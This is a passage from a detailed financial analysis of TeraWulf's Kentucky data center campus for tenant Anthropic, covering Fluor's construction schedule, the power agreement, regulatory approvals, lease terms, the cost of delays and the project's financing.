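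It is also unclear whether Fluor classes the contract as reimbursable, but the label would not settle much about who bears the risk. TeraWulf reimburses Fluor's costs up to the ceiling, and above it Fluor has the same risk as under a fixed price. The difference matters to investors. In 2025, Construction Dive reported that an Australian court ruling had forced Fluor to take a $653 million charge, while Fluor's executives pointed to a shift toward reimbursable megaprojects. In a November 2026 company report on Morningstar's *FLR* page, Krzysztof Smalec expected less fixed-price work to improve Fluor's risk profile. A low ceiling at Justified would work against that improvement.

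Fluor has been cautious about data centers. In March, Construction Dive noted that the company had called them a key source of growth on recent earnings calls. By August, Breuer was ranking power first and data centers second, and said that many data center projects did not suit Fluor. But Breuer also promised to pursue the right opportunity "with full force" and said Fluor was working very closely with its client in Kentucky.

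The TeraWulf contract is probably one of those exceptions. TeraWulf paid Fluor to plan and design the campus before the two companies settled the commercial terms, which is also how Fluor is approaching its gas power projects. That gave Fluor more than seven months to study the job before announcing a commitment to build it. Fluor has shown little sign of a wider move into data centers. On the November call, it said it expected many more major contracts in power and mining.

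## The construction schedule and what could delay it

TeraWulf plans to deliver the first data halls at Justified in late 2027 and the last in the second quarter of 2028. It has not published dates for the individual buildings. Fluor could finish one building per quarter within that range, or work on all three at once and finish halls in each.

According to Griffin, these are target dates for halls to be ready for service. A building can look finished months before its halls are ready.

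### Why a finished building may not be deliverable

Mechanical completion is the point when crews have installed and connected the equipment and checked it with the power off, for example by filling the pipes and looking for leaks. The next step is energization, when crews first connect the equipment to its permanent power supply. Temporary power is enough for tools and lighting but not for the cooling plant of a large data center.

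Most commissioning, or testing, has to wait for energization. TeraWulf can hand a hall over to Anthropic once it has passed the agreed tests. At Lake Mariner, halls have to pass Level 4 before handover.

Testing is slow partly because a new hall has few or no computers, so engineers normally bring in load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the computers would. They run the hall at full load and check that the backup supply works. If a breaker trips when it shouldn't, the team has to find the fault, fix it and usually repeat the test. Fixing a control setting may take hours, but replacing a damaged transformer can take months.

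The first hall in a building usually takes more work than later ones, because the substation, the main cables and much of the cooling plant often serve several halls and must all be running before the first hall can pass its tests. Later halls can then follow quickly, but a fault in the shared equipment can delay the whole building.

A hall may still lack permits after it has passed every test. Local inspectors normally have to approve a building before people can work in it, and the owner usually needs an air permit for the backup generators.

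### The July and November schedules

When TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease in July, it gave a slightly different schedule.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First capacity | Second half of 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Last capacity | Early 2028 | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Milestone | Placed into service | Ready for service |

TeraWulf's November estimate for the first capacity, late 2027, is narrower than the target it set in July, the second half of 2027. The company can still meet that target, but it has ruled out delivery in July or August 2027.

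The delivery date for the last capacity has probably slipped. The original target of "early 2028" most naturally means the first quarter, and the second quarter runs to the end of June, so the latest date in the range has moved back by about three months. Delivery in April would be close to the original target, but delivery in late June would clearly miss it.

The schedule now ends later than it did, and the change of milestone does not explain why. A hall is normally ready for service before the tenant puts it into service, so switching to the earlier milestone should have brought the dates forward. The two phrases may also mean the same thing here, since American tax law treats an asset as placed in service once it is ready and available for use. In that case, the old and new dates are directly comparable.

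Griffin reports no explanation from TeraWulf for the new range and writes that the company "continues to target" the November dates. If that was TeraWulf's wording, the company either adopted the new range before the call or does not consider it a change. Four months of design work could explain the extra time for the last building, but TeraWulf has not given that reason.

### Progress on the site

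In October, some analysts were calling TeraWulf's unfinished data centers stranded assets, meaning investments that might never recover their cost. Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*, reported that Prager thought most critics had the building sequence backwards. At Justified, TeraWulf signed Anthropic as a tenant four months before it announced the full construction contract, so finished buildings with no tenant are unlikely, and construction delays are a more realistic risk.

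Site work began well before the November contract. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026) shows that demolition was in progress by mid-August, with air monitoring to protect workers and neighbors. TeraWulf had also completed environmental site assessments and joined a state program for former industrial land. By early November, crews were installing pilings.

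It is unclear how much of the smelter was still standing when the piling started. Crews can build on one cleared area while others demolish the next, which saves time as long as they don't find buried foundations or contaminated soil. Such a find under the third building would not necessarily delay the first. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* treats the lease as a test of TeraWulf's strategy of reusing industrial land. The existing power lines save time, but demolition offsets some of that saving.

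Flooding on the Ohio River could also delay construction. The Kentucky Division of Water has given the project a permit to build in the river's floodplain, and the state has approved the project's plan for controlling runoff during construction. The river tends to run highest in late winter and spring, so flooding could interrupt foundation work in early 2027 or the final months of construction in early 2028. The energy plan does not specify whether the data center buildings stand in the floodplain or only roads and drains do.

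Design should be a smaller risk. Khan expected the last drawings by 1 December, and crews were still working on the foundations, so Fluor should have few of the delays that arise when builders have to wait for drawings.

Equipment is less certain. If TeraWulf places its last long-lead orders at the end of 2026, as it seems to expect, a transformer with a 12-month wait would arrive at the end of 2027. That would be too late for the first hall and would leave three to six months to install and test the transformer in the last one. TeraWulf has presumably already ordered the equipment for the first building, so late orders would mostly affect the buildings due in 2028.

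Labor may be the hardest thing to secure. TeraWulf expects 800 to 1,000 construction jobs. That looks low given that Lake Mariner had about 1,000 electricians alone at its peak, unless the figure is an average over the whole project. About 60 people came to a local hiring event in February, and more than 35 companies attended an event for contractors. Hancock County is unlikely to supply enough electricians and pipefitters, and Fluor will have to bring many in from elsewhere.

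Khan told investors that the Fluor contract includes schedule protections, but Griffin's account does not describe them. They may require Fluor to pay damages if it finishes late.

### How Lake Mariner compares

TeraWulf has 11 to 14 months from the announcement of the Fluor contract on 4 November 2026 to deliver the first hall, and 17 to 20 months to deliver the last. These estimates assume "late 2027" means October to December. If the companies signed the contract some weeks before announcing it, both periods are slightly longer.

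TeraWulf held its formal kickoff meeting with Fluor on 10 March, almost eight months before the announcement. If the last hall is ready at the end of June 2028, Fluor will have worked on the project for nearly 28 months.

Lake Mariner is the obvious comparison, but TeraWulf's record there is short. The company began to earn recurring rent from data centers only in the second half of 2025 (TeraWulf, 2025). The dates of its construction contracts at Lake Mariner are not public, so the fairest way to compare the two schedules is to measure each from the tenant's commitment. Fluidstack made its first lease commitment at Lake Mariner in August 2025, and TeraWulf announced on 18 August that Fluidstack had also taken CB5 (TeraWulf, 2025). Anthropic's lease dates from 6 July 2026.

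| Capacity | Delivery | Months after the lease | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner CB3 | 13 July 2026 | About 11 | Lease started |
| Lake Mariner CB4, last halls | End of 2026 | About 16 | Forecast |
| Lake Mariner CB5 | End of March 2027 | About 19 | Forecast |
| Justified, first halls | Late 2027 | 15–18 | Forecast |
| Justified, last halls | Second quarter of 2028 | 21–24 | Forecast |

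On this measure, TeraWulf has allowed two to five months more for the last halls at Justified than it expects to need for CB5. The first halls should take four to seven months longer than CB3 did. The real differences are probably a little larger, because the Lake Mariner dates are for halls that are online or earning rent, which normally comes after they are ready for service.

Justified needs the extra time because the Kentucky site still had a smelter to demolish, while Lake Mariner was already a working campus with power, roads and crews in place. The Justified lease also covers 401 MW in one project, compared with 168 MW each for CB4 and CB5, and TeraWulf's first buildings were smaller still. However, TeraWulf now has a design to copy and has hired Fluor to coordinate the work.

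These intervals measure how fast TeraWulf builds. They are less useful for judging whether it finishes on time, which would require the target dates it set at the start of each building. CB4 and CB5 should provide some evidence soon, because both are due while Fluor is still early in its work in Hawesville. A long delay at either would be a reason to doubt the Kentucky schedule, especially if slow testing or a shortage of electricians caused it.

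### When power becomes available

The electricity agreement commits Big Rivers and Kenergy to supply up to 482 MW but sets no date for energizing the buildings. Five 161-kilovolt circuits already serve the site, and Big Rivers will deliver the power where they connect to TeraWulf's equipment. The agreement treats the utilities' existing facilities as sufficient for the full 482 MW.

Most of the new electrical work is therefore on TeraWulf's side of the connection. TeraWulf has to provide the equipment that receives the power, along with land for any new substation the utilities need.

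If the supply requires new utility equipment, TeraWulf must deposit the estimated cost with Big Rivers and later pay the actual cost. The agreement sets no deadline for Big Rivers to build the equipment. If the utilities were late, TeraWulf could not recover lost rent from them, because the agreement excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. It also suspends the parties' duties, other than payment, during events beyond their control, including floods and material shortages.

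TeraWulf can buy power at the utilities' standard industrial rates while it builds and tests the campus. The special terms for the data center start on the agreement's Construction Completion Date. This is the first day of the month after TeraWulf reports that construction is complete or after its demand exceeds 50 MW over a half-hour period, whichever happens first.

The 50 MW threshold is low for a 482 MW site. A hall of the average size at CB4 has 42 MW of critical IT load, and at the planned ratio of about 1.20 it would draw:

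42 MW × 1.20 ≈ 50 MW

One busy hall could therefore start the 15-year term while most of the campus was still under construction. Testing with load banks could also start it before any hall generated rent.

That threshold matters financially to TeraWulf because, once the special terms apply, it must pay the transmission charge and the surcharges on at least its full contracted demand, even if it uses only a fraction of it. Together these come to more than $26 million a year. If the first hall opened on time and the other buildings were six months late, TeraWulf would owe about $13 million over those six months for a connection it was hardly using. The lease may let TeraWulf pass some of this cost on to Anthropic, but its terms are not public.

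TeraWulf also has to forecast its demand well in advance. The regional market, run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), works in planning years that start on 1 June. Big Rivers has to secure capacity for each year by paying power plants to be available. If TeraWulf passes the threshold in late 2027, its estimate for the year starting in June 2028 will have been due by 1 October 2027, possibly before it has delivered any halls. It must then prepay for the capacity or provide security for the cost. If the last building is late, TeraWulf can reduce the estimate only if the utilities agree and market rules allow it.

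The agreement itself needed several approvals before it could take effect:

- The boards of Big Rivers, Kenergy and TeraWulf's subsidiary had to approve it, as did the Kentucky Public Service Commission, MISO and the Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to rural cooperatives.
- MISO had to approve the arrangements for running the campus at its full 482 MW.
- Big Rivers had to secure enough transmission rights, either from Century Aluminum or elsewhere.
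- The parties had to transfer or replace Century's agreements on power cuts and on the relays that disconnect faulty equipment.

The Commission has given its approval. The status of the MISO and Rural Utilities Service approvals is less clear, and TeraWulf (2026) did not mention either when it announced the Commission's decision. The parties can waive the approvals if they all agree.

Any party may withdraw if the conditions remain unmet on 20 September 2027, 18 months after the date of the agreement. That would be very late for TeraWulf to lose its supply, because the first halls are due within about three months of that date. But the utilities have little reason to withdraw, since they would give up more than $26 million a year.

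TeraWulf also has a deadline to start using the power. Any party may end the agreement if the Construction Completion Date has not arrived within three years of the agreement taking effect. Counting from the Commission's approval, the deadline would be August 2029 at the earliest, unless the parties waived the approval condition. TeraWulf could meet it with about 50 MW of demand, and would still have time to spare if the first building were a year late.

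### The regulatory case and local objections

The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the agreement in case 2026-00115 on 21 August 2026, five months after the parties signed it. The commission found that the agreement protected existing customers and provided for "adequate and reliable service", and authorized Big Rivers and Kenergy to carry it out.

Under Kentucky law, a party has 20 days to ask the Commission to rehear a case and, if it does not, 30 days to challenge the order in court. Both periods had passed by the time Fluor and TeraWulf announced their contract, and no challenge appears in press coverage of the project, so the case probably no longer threatens the schedule.

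While the case was open, the main concern was that other customers could end up paying for the data center. The state attorney general, who represents utility customers in such cases, asked Big Rivers about the risks, including that it might invest in equipment for TeraWulf and be left with the cost if the campus used less power than planned. Big Rivers replied that most of the equipment already existed and that TeraWulf would pay for any upgrades. It also cited TeraWulf's security deposits and the minimum charges, which apply even if the computers are idle.

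The cooperative's answers could affect the schedule as well as cost. If the agreement exposed other customers to more risk, it might have needed new terms, and the Commission would have had to approve any amendment. TeraWulf would then have had to choose between waiting and spending heavily on construction without an approved power supply.

A late change in state policy could have caused a similar delay. Governor Andy Beshear issued an executive order on 6 August. TeraWulf submitted its energy plan under that order on 14 August, arguing that the electricity agreement already met the order's requirements and needed no changes. The Commission approved the agreement a week later. It is unclear from the published record whether the Energy and Environment Cabinet also had to approve the plan.

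Residents had raised their concerns from the start. About 200 people attended TeraWulf's first public meeting in February, where the company addressed water use, noise and electricity rates. In July, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reported that local opposition had attracted attention in Washington. All four members of the Commission took questions at the July meeting in the county high school. Judge Executive Roberts, the county's elected leader, supported the project and wrote to the Commission and the Cabinet in August to praise TeraWulf's dealings with the community.

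On water, TeraWulf replied that the campus would use a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates the same liquid instead of continually drawing in more. The smelter used 550,000 gallons a day. According to TeraWulf, the cooling system will take no water from the Ohio River, and the data center will not use municipal drinking water for its operations. The state has nevertheless approved a water withdrawal for the project, up to the volume it historically allowed the smelter. The energy plan gives no purpose for the withdrawal. The water could be for construction, or TeraWulf could draw groundwater for the campus. Since the state has already approved the withdrawal, objections about water are unlikely to stop work.

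Noise and air quality could still affect the schedule. TeraWulf was still assessing noise in August, when Fluor's engineers were already well into the design. If the assessment showed a need for quieter fans or sound barriers, Fluor would have to add them to drawings that were nearly complete by November and might have to change equipment orders.

In August, TeraWulf had not yet applied for the air permit covering its backup generators and fire pumps. The permit it plans to seek limits a site's emissions and normally involves a public comment period, so residents could object again. TeraWulf has time to get the permit before late 2027, but without it Fluor might be unable to install or test the generators, and a hall that needs them for backup could not complete its tests.

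## How completed data halls start the Anthropic lease

After Fluor has finished and tested a data hall, Anthropic still has to accept it before the rent on that hall starts.

### From the last test to the first rent

TeraWulf has not announced how Anthropic will accept halls at Justified. In data center leases the usual steps are these:

1. The contractor reports that a hall is complete and hands over the test results.
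2. The landlord checks the results against the construction contract and takes over the hall. Minor defects go on a "punch list" for the contractor to fix later.
3. The landlord notifies the tenant, which has a set number of days to inspect the hall and object.
4. The tenant accepts the hall, or the time for objections runs out. This sets the commencement date, and rent becomes payable.

Disputes are most likely at the third step. A scratched door belongs on the punch list, while a cooling loop that cannot handle the full load is a good reason to refuse the hall. The parties could disagree about whether a backup pump that works but keeps setting off an alarm justifies refusal, and the outcome would affect when rent starts.

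Lake Mariner gives some idea of how long the last steps take. On its August earnings call, TeraWulf (2026) said that the first hall in CB4 was in commissioning and that the company would begin energizing it in late September. In early November the tenant's equipment was running there, but rent had not started. If TeraWulf kept to its September date, at least five weeks passed between when it began energizing the hall and when rent started.

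A building's halls also come online over a period of months. TeraWulf planned to begin energizing CB5 in very early January and expects all 168 MW to be online by the end of March. If a building at Justified takes as long, its rent will take about a quarter to reach its full amount. Google's support for that building will start only when the last hall is delivered. At CB3, completing delivery put $600 million of Google's support for Fluidstack into effect.

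Anthropic could itself delay a hall, for example by installing its cooling equipment late. In such cases, leases commonly start the rent on the day the hall would have been ready without the tenant's delay.

TeraWulf has already had to change the order of construction for a tenant at Lake Mariner, the AI cloud company Core42, which asked for extra fit-out work after signing its contract. Khan said on the *WULF Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that the companies had revised the monthly charge, that the changes had triggered no penalties, and that revenue would still start in line with Core42's own deployment schedule. The remark about penalties suggests that the contract included some, presumably for late delivery.

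### The length and value of the lease

When TeraWulf (2026) announced the Anthropic deal in July, it described a single 20-year lease of about 401 MW, with about $19 billion of rent over the initial term. Moadel reported that TeraWulf disclosed leases across three buildings in November, with the same total capacity and value. The companies may have split the original lease so that each building could have its own Google agreement, or there may have been three leases from the start, which TeraWulf called one lease for simplicity.

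Separate leases would limit TeraWulf's losses from a problem with one building. If the third building were extremely late, Anthropic might be able to end that lease but would still have to pay for the other two buildings. A cross-default clause, which makes a breach of one lease count as a breach of the others, would remove much of that protection. TeraWulf has not disclosed whether the leases contain one.

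Anthropic can renew the lease twice, for five years each time. 凤凰网 calculates from the delivery schedule that the initial term would end in 2047 or 2048, and that both renewals would extend the lease to 2057 or 2058. The $19 billion covers only the initial term. TeraWulf cannot count on rent after that because Anthropic decides whether to renew.

TeraWulf may need to extend its electricity agreement twice to cover just the initial lease term. If the agreement's first 15 years start in late 2027, when the first hall is drawing power, one five-year extension would end in late 2047, several months before the leases on the last halls end.

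Prager said in July that the lease also "creates a framework for future expansion". The 790-acre campus reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) should have enough land, but power is the tighter limit. At the planned efficiency, 401 MW of computing uses the whole grid connection, so a fourth building would need more electricity than the utilities have agreed to supply.

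At the average of $950 million a year, Anthropic's rent per megawatt is:

$950 million ÷ 401 MW ≈ $2.37 million per MW per year

This looks high compared with Lake Mariner. TeraWulf expects about $700 million of annualized lease revenue by the end of March 2027, when it should have 438 MW in operation there. That is about $1.6 million per megawatt.

Much of the difference may come from annual increases. TeraWulf has not announced the rate, but if Anthropic's rent rose by, for example, 3% a year, the first year's rent would be about $707 million, or $1.76 million per megawatt, and the last year's would be about $1.24 billion. Justified is also more expensive to build, at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, compared with the roughly $8.9 million Griffin reports for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner project.

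### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose one building holds a third of the computing load and all its halls open three months late. Ignoring annual increases, the rent that TeraWulf would not receive on time is:

$950 million × 1/3 × 3/12 ≈ $79 million

With 3% annual increases, the figure would be about $59 million, because the delay affects the first year, when rent is lowest. A delay to one 42 MW hall, the average size at CB4, would postpone about $25 million at the average rent.

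Whether TeraWulf eventually gets this money depends on when the lease ends. If the 20 years run from each hall's commencement date, the lease on a hall that opens three months late also ends three months later, and Anthropic still pays for the full 20 years. If the lease ends on a fixed date, Anthropic rents the late hall for three months less, and TeraWulf permanently loses that rent.

Leases with several commencement dates can also set a single end date for a whole building, so the tenant does not have to move out one hall at a time. The table shows the effect on the $25 million if the last hall in a building were three months late and the others were on time.

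| End of the lease | Effect on rent |
|---|---|
| 20 years after each hall starts | $25 million postponed |
| 20 years after the building's first hall starts | $25 million lost |
| 20 years after the building's last hall starts | $25 million postponed, and the other halls pay for three extra months |
| Fixed calendar date | $25 million lost |

凤凰网 assumes in its end dates that the 20 years run from delivery. That is the most natural reading of a 20-year lease with phased delivery, but TeraWulf did not state this explicitly in its July announcement.

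At an interest rate of 8%, $79 million in rent paid 20 years late is worth about $17 million at the time TeraWulf first expected it. The delay would therefore cost TeraWulf about $62 million in present value, even if Anthropic eventually paid in full. If the lease had a fixed end date, TeraWulf would never receive that rent and would lose the full $79 million.

In both cases, TeraWulf would have $79 million less cash in 2028 to pay interest and run the campus.

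### What Anthropic could claim for late delivery

TeraWulf did not mention remedies for late delivery when it announced the lease, and press coverage of the November agreements does not describe any. Anthropic very probably has some, because a tenant that plans to install about $10 billion of computers would be unlikely to sign without a deadline.

Data center leases usually set a delivery date for each phase and often allow a short grace period. If the hall is still late after that, the tenant may get rent credits, which are days of free rent once the hall opens. Leases commonly give one free day for each day of delay, and some give two if the delay becomes long. The landlord may instead owe cash damages or part of the tenant's cost of renting space elsewhere. Most leases excuse delays caused by the tenant, and many excuse those caused by events such as floods.

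If Anthropic received one free day for each day of delay, the late building in the example would cost TeraWulf much more. It would open three months late, and Anthropic would then occupy it for another three months without paying. TeraWulf would miss six months of expected rent, about $158 million. It might recover the first three months' rent at the end of the lease, but it would permanently lose the rent for the three free months.

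Even so, the credit might not cover Anthropic's loss. A third of the computing equipment would cost about $3.3 billion. If Anthropic had already bought it, had nowhere else to use it and expected it to last five years, leaving it idle for three months would waste about $167 million of its value, more than twice the $79 million credit. Anthropic would lose less if it could delay its equipment orders or send the computers to another site, which is one reason a tenant wants early warning of a delay.

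The most serious remedy is termination. Leases for unfinished buildings often include an outside date, after which the tenant can cancel if the landlord has not delivered. If Anthropic canceled the lease on one of the three buildings, TeraWulf would lose about $6.3 billion in lease value over 20 years. It would keep the nearly finished building but need a new tenant and probably new terms with its lenders.

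Anthropic would have little reason to cancel if the building were almost ready. A replacement of about 134 MW would be hard to find at short notice, and a new building would take longer than finishing this one. Anthropic could still use the threat of canceling to demand lower rent or larger credits in return for more time.

After the end of June, TeraWulf and Fluidstack amended some of their Lake Mariner leases to add capacity, raise the rent to cover work that Fluidstack had requested, and set new delivery schedules for each hall. TeraWulf now measures its progress at CB5 against the new dates. Fluidstack's requests probably made it easier for TeraWulf to get more time. If Fluor caused a delay at Justified, TeraWulf would have a much weaker case for new dates and would probably have to give Anthropic something in exchange.

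### Whether Fluor's damages would cover the claim

Any damages Fluor owes for late completion would go to TeraWulf, which would have to settle with Anthropic separately. Suppose the lease gives Anthropic one rent-free day for each day of delay, and Fluor owes damages equal to a building's average daily rent, about $870,000. If the building is 91 days late and Fluor is responsible for every day, Fluor pays TeraWulf about $79 million, and TeraWulf gives Anthropic a rent credit of the same value.

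Fluor's payment matches the credit, but TeraWulf is still worse off because it has also gone three months without rent. The payment can cover either the credit or the lost rent. Covering both would take a rate of about $1.7 million a day for one building, which few contractors would accept.

TeraWulf would face another gap if its agreement with Fluor excused delays that the lease did not. For example, if a transformer that TeraWulf had ordered arrived late, Fluor might get 30 extra days while the lease gave TeraWulf none. Fluor would then pay for 61 days, about $53 million, and TeraWulf would have to cover the other $26 million of the credit.

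Such gaps can arise from several terms that normally appear in both contracts. To know whether Fluor's damages would be enough, an investor would need to compare these:

| Term | Problem for TeraWulf if the contracts differ |
|---|---|
| Completion date | Anthropic's deadline passes before Fluor's |
| Completion test | Fluor finishes a hall that Anthropic can still refuse |
| Part of the campus covered | Anthropic can claim for one late hall, but Fluor owes damages only for a late building |
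| Excused delays | Fluor gets extra days that TeraWulf does not |
| Daily amount | Fluor pays less per day than TeraWulf owes |
| Limit on damages | Fluor reaches its limit while Anthropic's credits keep growing |

None of these terms is known for either contract. Khan said the Fluor agreement includes schedule protections, but it is unclear whether they match the lease terms.

Developers often protect themselves by giving the contractor an earlier deadline than the one in the lease. If Fluor owed TeraWulf a hall on 1 December and TeraWulf owed it to Anthropic on 1 February, Fluor could be two months late before Anthropic had a claim. Fluor might be paying TeraWulf damages during those two months, which would help replace the missing rent. However, the earlier deadline gives Fluor a tighter schedule, and contractors tend to charge for that.

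If Anthropic canceled a lease, damages for delay would cover little of TeraWulf's loss. Contractors' liability is usually limited, so TeraWulf could not expect Fluor to replace $6.3 billion of rent.

### When Anthropic needs the capacity

In July, TeraWulf presented its delivery dates as its own expectations and did not give a date by which Anthropic needed the campus. Its first target was to bring "initial capacity" online in the second half of 2027, but SiliconANGLE pointed out that TeraWulf had not specified how much. One 42 MW hall, about a tenth of the campus, would meet that target.

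The lease is probably more precise and sets a date for each hall, as the amended Fluidstack leases do. Anthropic has to order its computers well ahead and arrange for crews to install them. If a hall is late, the computers may sit in a warehouse while newer models come onto the market, and if it is early, Anthropic may have to pay rent on an empty room. Prager said in August that TeraWulf was working with Fluidstack and Google at Lake Mariner to have halls ready when the hardware arrives, and Anthropic will need the same coordination in Kentucky.

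The latest delivery date has moved from early 2028 to the end of June 2028. If the lease deadlines follow the July schedule closely, a hall delivered in June 2028 could entitle Anthropic to credits. The hall would be on time if TeraWulf negotiated a few months of margin, or if the two companies have agreed on new dates since July.

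## Paying for construction before rent begins

Fluor will have done most of its work before Anthropic pays any rent. Contractors on large projects usually bill the owner every month because they have to pay crews, subcontractors and equipment makers during construction. Owners often hold back 5% or 10% of each bill until the building is complete, but Fluor's margins are too thin for it to cover the rest itself for a year or more. If TeraWulf stopped paying, Fluor could normally stop work after giving notice.

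TeraWulf had put about $353 million into Justified by 30 June. If it spends the rest of its $4 billion to $4.5 billion budget evenly over the following two years, the average bill, to Fluor and everyone else, is:

($4.0–4.5 billion − $0.35 billion) ÷ 24 months ≈ $150–175 million per month

That is at least twice the whole company's third-quarter revenue. Construction spending usually starts slowly and peaks in the middle, so some months in 2027 will probably cost much more. The first rent will not help much, because a 42 MW hall would bring in about $8 million a month at the average rent, and lenders usually have first claim on that money.

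### Money raised so far

TeraWulf sold 54.51 million shares at $19 each in April 2026, raising about $1.04 billion, according to 凤凰网. The company said it would use the money for construction at Hawesville, repayment of a bridge loan, new sites, and general corporate purposes. It didn't say how much would go to each, so Hawesville's share could be anything up to the full sum, less fees. The $353 million is a firmer figure for what TeraWulf invested there, although it may have spent some of that before April.

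The bridge loan makes the split harder to work out. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. A TeraWulf filing from March, reproduced by the investor site Boardroom Alpha, describes a $500 million loan facility for building the Hawesville data center. TeraWulf could draw the money in stages and had to repay it within 364 days. If this is the loan that TeraWulf planned to repay from the share sale, part of the repayment money also paid for Hawesville indirectly.

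The borrower was Raylan Data, the subsidiary that later became Anthropic's landlord. The filing calls Justified DataPower the "Real Estate Guarantor", which supports the idea that it owns the land.

| Source | Amount | Connection to Hawesville |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March 2026 | Up to $500 million | For Hawesville only |
| Share sale, April 2026 | About $1.04 billion | One of four listed uses |
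| Revolving credit line, 2026 | $250 million, expanded in October | Available to the company generally |
| Sale of the Abernathy stake, July 2026 | TeraWulf had invested $450 million | Proceeds available for other projects |
| High-yield bonds, planned for December 2026 | About $5 billion | For Hawesville, not yet sold |

Adding up the table would overstate what TeraWulf has to spend. The share sale may have repaid the bridge loan, and the credit line is money the company can borrow but doesn't yet have. The Abernathy figure is what TeraWulf had invested in the Texas venture. The data center website Baxtel reported that the company planned to put the proceeds into other projects, of which Justified is only one.

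The table excludes the $3.2 billion of bonds that TeraWulf sold in October 2025 because another subsidiary, WULF Compute, issued them to build Lake Mariner. About $1 billion of spending remained on that project at the end of September.

On the November earnings call, Prager said that TeraWulf already had the equity its current plan required and would borrow the rest through the company that owns the project. That spares shareholders another share sale at a price much lower than April's. At the 4 November close of $11.70, TeraWulf would have had to issue about 89 million shares to raise as much as it did in April, about 62% more than it issued then.

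### The planned $5 billion bond

In July, Fleury was planning to borrow about $3.5 billion. 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, described the plan as a mix of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans. High-yield or "junk" bonds carry ratings below investment grade, and leveraged loans are their equivalent in the loan market, usually with a floating interest rate. TeraWulf had never borrowed in the leveraged loan market. It expected the investment bank Morgan Stanley to lead the deal and some of the banks behind its credit line to take part.

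By December the plan had grown. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that TeraWulf would sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds within days and add about $1 billion of its own equity. The December coverage mentions no leveraged loan. As of 4 December, TeraWulf had not sold the bonds, and their rating and price were not settled.

The July figures of $3.5 billion in debt and $1 billion in equity add up to $4.5 billion, which fits the construction budget. The December figures add up to $6 billion, which is $1.5 billion to $2 billion more than TeraWulf's November estimate of the development cost.

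Interest probably explains some of the difference. A bond issuer normally receives all the money at the start and pays interest even on the part it has not yet spent. At 7%, interest on $5 billion of bonds would be $350 million a year, or about $525 million by the middle of 2028. TeraWulf would also have to pay the banks' fees and might have to keep a cash reserve for bondholders. If the campus cost $4.8 billion, at the top of the company's range per megawatt, about $700 million would remain unexplained after interest. Faisal treats the larger sum as a sign of rising costs across AI infrastructure, but also describes the original $3.5 billion as debt for the first phases only. If so, part of the increase comes from financing more of the campus at once.

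With $1 billion of equity, TeraWulf would still need to borrow $3 billion to $3.5 billion if the November cost estimate is right, or the full $5 billion if the December plan is right.

If the $1 billion of equity includes the $353 million invested by June, TeraWulf had about $650 million left, enough for roughly four months of spending at the average rate. The money would probably last longer, because demolition and foundations cost less than the electrical work that follows. But TeraWulf would struggle to build through 2027 without the bonds or other financing. It could draw on its credit line for a while or accept a higher interest rate. It could also ask Fluor to slow down, but that would delay the rent.

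### What Google has promised

A construction loan, a completion guarantee and a lease guarantee protect against different problems. Suppose TeraWulf ran out of cash in early 2028 with the third building half finished. A construction loan would let it keep paying Fluor, but TeraWulf would have to repay the loan. A completion guarantee would require the guarantor to finish the building or pay for the remaining work. A lease guarantee would not help, because it covers a tenant's obligations and the tenant would not yet owe rent on the building.

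Google has given a lease guarantee, and the planned bonds would serve as a construction loan, but no one has announced a completion guarantee for Justified. The closest substitute is Fluor's contract, which requires Fluor to build the campus only as long as TeraWulf pays it. Fluor's liability is also probably capped. Lenders to projects like this often ask the developer's parent company to guarantee completion, but TeraWulf's own resources are small compared with the cost of the campus.

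As 凤凰网 describes the three credit support agreements, they work in this order:

1. The last data hall in a building reaches its commencement date, and Google's support for that building begins.
2. Anthropic fails to pay or goes bankrupt.
3. Google receives the notice that the agreement requires.
4. Google pays the rent that is due and replaces Anthropic as the tenant. In specified circumstances it can pay a termination fee instead.

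At the average rent, a building earns about $26 million a month. If Anthropic missed a month's payment on a finished building, Google would pay the $26 million and take on the rest of the lease. This is better for a bondholder than a promise to cover a fixed number of payments, because the building would have a new and much stronger tenant.

On the November call, Fleury said that taking over the lease was mandatory and that the alternative, a termination fee, would reduce debt. The fee would therefore go at least partly to TeraWulf's lenders. Google could then take the equity in Raylan, the landlord, in return for paying down Raylan's debt. Press accounts do not cover how the parties would calculate the fee or whether it would pay off the whole debt.

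Google charges for this support. Faisal reports that Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay for it, while Griffin reports that TeraWulf can recover the cost from the tenant. Both reports could be true if TeraWulf pays Google and passes some or all of the cost on to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, Google took warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf instead.

Google's support may not last long, because it ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028. The last building is due by the end of June that year. If Anthropic met the rating condition in April, Google's support for that building might never begin. Bondholders would then depend on Anthropic's own credit, which would be good, though not as good as Google's. The published terms do not specify whether the support would resume after a later downgrade.

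That rating is not certain. Anthropic has plenty of cash after raising about $81 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, but the investment firm Blackstone has told investors that a rating may not immediately follow the listing. The bond sale is based on the expectation that Anthropic will get a rating soon, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026).

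### When one hall is late

The last-hall condition matters most when a building is nearly complete. Suppose a building has four equal halls, and the fourth opens six months after the other three because a transformer failed during testing.

Anthropic pays about $119 million in rent on the three open halls over the six months, at the average rate. Google's support for the building has not begun, so it covers none of that rent. If Anthropic stopped paying in the fourth month, TeraWulf could claim only against Anthropic. Rushing to finish the last hall would probably not help, since Google is unlikely to have agreed to take on a lease already in default.

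| | Three halls open | All four open |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic, per year | About $238 million | About $317 million |
| Rent with Google's support | None | All of it |

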